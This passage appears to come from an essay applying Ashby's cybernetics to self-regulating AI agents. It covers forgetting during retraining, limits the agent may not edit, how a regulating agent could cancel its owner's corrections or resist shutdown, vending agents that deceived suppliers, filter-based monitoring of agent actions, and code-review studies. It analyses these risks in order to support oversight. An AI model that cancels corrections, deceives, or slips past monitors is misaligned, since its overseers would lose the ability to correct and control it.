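Notes are the easiest thing for the agent to change. It might write, "Restarting doesn't help when only the payment page fails." A note takes almost no effort to write and can be deleted, but it works only if the agent reads it at the right moment, and a bad note can mislead every later run.

A new tool, such as a script that switches to another payment company, is more dependable because the agent can test it on the copy before using it. Adding it also doesn't change the other tools, much as Ashby's partly separate subsystems could learn without disturbing one another.

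Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the same weights serve many skills. Two are enough to show the danger. Let a tiny model produce

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

For skill A, the input (1, 0) should give 1, and the weights (1, 0) achieve this. For skill B, the input (1, 1) should give 0. Ordinary training on B alone lowers both weights equally until the output is right, which happens at (0.5, −0.5). The answer for A has then dropped from 1 to 0.5, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

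The model could have kept both skills, since the weights (1, −1) give the right answer each time. Training would have found these weights if it had mixed in examples of A, a method known as replay, or kept w₁ fixed. The example shows that a model can forget even when it has enough capacity, but it doesn't show how much a model with billions of weights would forget.

Wang and colleagues recommend regular retraining for agents that run indefinitely. They leave open which old examples to replay, how to measure forgetting, and how to distinguish real improvement from noise, and they report no measurements of their own. They want retraining to reduce the variety that the model can't yet handle, but a count of that variety can hide a serious loss. For example, if a bakery's model goes from handling 50 faults to 55 but can no longer restore a backup, the bakery is worse off even though the count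 has improved.

For a month's work, the agent should change its notes first and its tools second, and should not change its weights. If the owner retrains the model, it should have to pass every old fault drill again before it works on the live site.

### What the agent may never change alone

The agent may not alter the five limits, the alarms, the log of its own actions, its spending cap, its permissions or its weights. It may not delete backups or customer data without approval. Some of these changes would let it silence an alarm without fixing the problem, and others would remove the means of recovering from a mistake.

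Each prohibition also removes a possible response. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) treats this as a loss of variety, which the organisation makes up for by referring excluded cases to people. For instance, the prohibition on deleting data is safe only if moving old logs frees enough space to last until someone answers.

### Grounds and tests

These recommendations have very different degrees of support:

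| Recommendation | Basis | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish faults that need different responses | Theorem; Zhong and Zhu's experiment agrees | Full readings against readings that merge two classes of fault |
| Set alarms by rate and repair time | Theorem, if both estimates are right | Rate-based against fixed alarms, with the same disk faults |
| Test the effect of every repair | Experiment, on specially designed tasks | Test orders against trust in success messages |
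| Move targets but keep the limits | Analogy with Khan's simulated animals | Extra capacity before busy weekends against constant capacity at the same total cost |
| Search daily for silent changes | Analogy with System 4; the interval follows from the assumed costs | Daily, weekly and no searches, with and without a hidden change on day 15 |
| Change methods after two failures | Analogy with the homeostat | Limits of two, five and no fixed number |
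| Change notes and tools before weights | Analogy with Ashby's separate subsystems | Each kind of change, followed by all the old fault drills |
| Keep the limits out of the agent's control | Theorem only in that the guarantees assume fixed limits | Fixed against editable limits, with outsiders measuring failed orders |

Every comparison should use the same model, budget and schedule of faults, or a better model could be mistaken for a better design. If one design survives the month 90% of the time and another 70%, a researcher would need about 60 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At £900 a run, those 120 runs would cost £108,000, so most of these tests would have to use a simulated site on which a month passes in a few hours.

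## Who sets the limits for a self-regulating AI agent (2025–2026)

The bakery's agent keeps failed orders below 1% because the owner chose that limit. If the limit came from another source, the agent would keep the site within it just as well. Ashby worked out this link between regulation and control right after his law of requisite variety.

### Control by way of a regulator

In the first table game, R can force a, b or c whichever row D picks. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* adds a controller, C, who tells R which letter to aim for. If R plays perfectly and obeys, C gets that letter every time. C can also ask for a sequence, such as a, b, a, c, c, a, and R will produce it whatever D does. Perfect regulation by R therefore gives C complete control of the outcome, and C doesn't need to see D's moves. Similarly, if the bakery's owner raises the target for spare capacity from 20% to 50%, the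 agent maintains 50% through crashes and busy mornings that she never hears about.

The result assumes that R can reach every target C might choose. In Ashby's five-row table, R can always force outcome a but not b. Similarly, an agent that is excellent at keeping a site open may be poor at closing it safely, and its record wouldn't reveal this. The result also assumes that C's choice reaches R intact and is what C really wants. The vending agents that deceived their suppliers regulated a bank balance well, but that was presumably not all their operators wanted.

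The result holds whether C is the agent's owner, a thief with the owner's password, or an old line in the agent's own notes.

### When a correction counts as a disturbance

A person can change an agent's target or act on its environment. If the agent in the first table is aiming for a but its owner wants b, she can get b by setting the target. If she can only pick rows, as D does, the agent answers every row with the column that gives a, so someone who saw only the outcomes couldn't tell that she had tried to change anything.

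A better regulator widens the gap between these two positions. If an agent hits its target 90% of the time, the owner gets b 90% of the time when she sets the target and at most 10% of the time when she has to work against the agent. If it hits its target 99% of the time, she gets b 99% of the time in the first case and at most 1% in the second.

Ashby's homeostat could receive both kinds of input. It cancelled out a reversed connection, but it kept to new limits because it could not move them back.

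The two are harder to keep apart in an AI agent, because both can arrive as text in the same context window. Suppose the owner writes on day 12, "Stop taking hotel orders." If the scaffold stores this as a change to the target, the agent enforces it for the rest of the month. But the scaffold may also repeat the original instructions every 20 to 50 steps to guard against goal drift, as Wang and colleagues recommend. If nobody has updated those instructions, the agent may treat the lack of hotel orders as a fault and start taking them again.

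For good regulation to serve the owner, the agent has to read its limits from a place that she can change and it can't, and measure errors against the latest limits. Its essential variables must not include keeping the old limits or staying switched on. It also needs a safe way to stop, since halting halfway through a database change can do damage.

To work against the person correcting it, the agent needs a target that the correction would disturb, some sign of the correction, and a response that cancels it. It doesn't need a desire for power, and the homeostat had none. Removing the agent's cancelling response is safer than hiding the correction, because an error-driven agent will eventually detect the correction through its effects.

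This argument shows what follows from each arrangement, but not which one a particular agent has. The owner can find out a little by lowering the spare-capacity target from 50% to 45% and checking whether the site's spare capacity falls to 45% and stays there. The result would be weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a bigger change, such as being switched off, which might disturb its other targets far more.

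People can also lose the ability to reset a target for financial reasons. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes an organisation that buys an expensive AI system, later wants something different from it, and is put off by the cost of changing or replacing it.

### One man-power

Even an owner who firmly controls the target is only one person, and her agent may take thousands of actions a day. Ashby discussed an extreme case in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He wrote that, by the law of requisite variety, Hitler's power to regulate Germany was "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly called his control total. Ashby added that the future would have to test this statement, and that its chief virtue for now was its exactness.

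The general in Ashby's exercise could dictate 360,000 bits of orders a day. At that rate, a dictator with 70 million subjects could settle one yes-or-no question a day for about one person in 200. This limits how finely he can regulate, but it is a poor measure of how much harm he can do, because a single bit can be the order to invade a country. The calculation also assumes that he is R (the regulator) and does all the regulating himself. His officials and police had variety of their own, and to the extent that they obeyed him, he was in the position of C (the controller), whose control Ashby discusses in the next section.

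In online discussions of AI safety, some people use the law of requisite variety to argue that human control will fail as AI systems grow, even if the systems are honest and helpful. A system might identify and truthfully report every potential problem, and ask a team of people whenever it is unsure. But as the system grows, it will ask more questions, and the people can't think any faster.

Suppose 100 agents each send a team one question an hour, and the team can answer 40 questions an hour. Each question has four equally likely answers, one of them right, so answering it takes two bits of information. The questions require 200 bits an hour, and the team supplies 80. After eight hours, 480 questions are waiting, and the team has to ignore them, guess, or stop some of the agents.

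The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion also assumes that the number of questions that matter keeps growing and that nobody is willing to stop the agents. The first assumption may be false. People might also be able to settle what they want in a limited exchange at the start, after which the agents would need few further answers.

### What a supervisor can do and what she does

The problem is harder if *Reframing AI Loss of Control* is right that only what a supervisor will do (her effective variety) counts towards meeting Ashby's law, not everything she can do (her intrinsic variety). Similarly, a heating system powerful enough for a blizzard will still let the house get cold if someone has capped its output to save fuel.

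The paper's account of a Starbucks promotion in South Korea shows how large the gap can be. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, the company advertised a tumbler it called a "tank" with a slogan that many people thought mocked the country's democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, someone had allegedly asked an AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. Seven people took part in the four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later and never sent to them for approval. The process had plenty of intrinsic variety, since people in it could have objected, but adding another approver probably wouldn't have helped.

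A supervisor's abilities can also weaken through disuse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fraction problems, they then solved 57%, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Short, school-style exercises are weak evidence about experts, but a supervisor who expects to take over when an agent fails would still be wise to keep doing some of the work herself.

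### How one person can supervise more

The best reply to the pessimistic argument is that a supervisor only has to match the variety that affects the outcomes she has chosen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to control a flock without controlling each sheep. If each of 50 sheep can be in any of four corners of a field, their positions have a variety of 100 bits. The shepherd may only need to know whether any sheep are still outside the pen, which is one bit, and can leave the rest to the dog.

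It can be hard to tell which differences matter, though, so even a simple requirement can take a lot of checking. For example, the rule that no outsider may read customers' data takes one line to write, but a flaw that breaks it could be in any of 10,000 lines of code.

Stating a target can also take very few bits. Over 1,000 rounds of the first table game, R has to deal with moves by D that can carry 1,585 bits. C names the target letter once, which takes 1.585 bits. Real targets can be stated this briefly only when the agent already understands most of what the person means. Someone who asks a colleague for a catchy slogan doesn't have to add that it shouldn't embarrass the company, but an AI tool may treat making it catchy as the whole task.

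A supervisor can also delegate, including to automated checks. Suppose a group of agents takes 800 actions an hour, eight of them harmful, and a supervisor can examine 50. If she picks at random, she will find one harmful action every two hours on average. If a filter flags 40 actions an hour, including 90% of the harmful ones, she can examine all 40 and find about seven harmful actions an hour, 14 times as many.

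She should spend her other ten examinations on randomly chosen actions that the filter passed. If the filter broke and stopped flagging harmful actions, these checks would give her a 57% chance of finding one within eight hours. If she looked only at flagged actions, she would see more false alarms than usual and might conclude that the agents had improved.

If a second filter caught 90% of the harmful actions the first one missed, about one would get through every 12 hours instead of about ten. But two filters built on the same model may miss the same things, much as Anthropic's shop agent and the agent acting as its chief executive shared many blind spots.

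Filtering may only move the work elsewhere. When AI tools made it easy to mass-produce low-quality survey papers, a large open-access archive began requiring computer-science surveys to pass peer review at a journal or conference first. This reduced the reading for the archive's moderators but presumably added to the work of the journals' reviewers.

Delegates also work towards whatever the supervisor measures. If a delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for scanning each parcel at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the parcel there and keep it. Every delegate is a regulator with its own target, so the supervisor must be able to set and correct those targets as well.

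### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep detailed records of how developers check one another's work. A developer proposes a change to a program in a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before merging it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

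The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By the end of the study, it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels. To estimate the effect of the tools, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they first used AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with further use.

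Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. They could presumably still reject any change they read, so their intrinsic variety was much the same. Their effective variety probably fell, although reviewers may also approve a change without comment because it is good.

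He and colleagues found that the rate at which the company reversed merged changes stayed flat, as did later fixes. Automated checks or better code may have made up for the reduced human review. But if the rate is per pull request, twice as many changes would mean about twice as many reversals. Reversals also include only faults that somebody noticed, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years.

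The study has other limits. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, and the comparison between colleagues measured output, so it can't show how much AI use itself changed the quality of review. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and paid for tools without usage limits. The study also doesn't show that people had lost control, since managers set the goal themselves. In Ashby's terms, management was C, and it got the number it had asked for, which didn't include careful review.

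Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where AI pull requests were typically less likely than others to be reviewed by someone other than their author. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect which developers use AI. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no detectable AI use. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no reviews or comments from anyone else.

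By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than those from humans. But comments are an uncertain measure of human attention, because review bots wrote about half of them at the company that He and colleagues studied.

A company can measure its reviewers' effective variety more directly by planting known faults and removing any that get through before they reach customers. Suppose reviewers reject 18 out of 20 planted faults in spring but only 11 out of 20 in autumn, after their load has doubled. The company has good reason to slow the agents down or improve its automated checks, even if output is still rising. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recommends giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and going back a step when they do worse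 than whatever they replaced. A company that followed this advice but judged its agents only by the number of merged changes would keep giving them more responsibility while its reviewers missed more faults.
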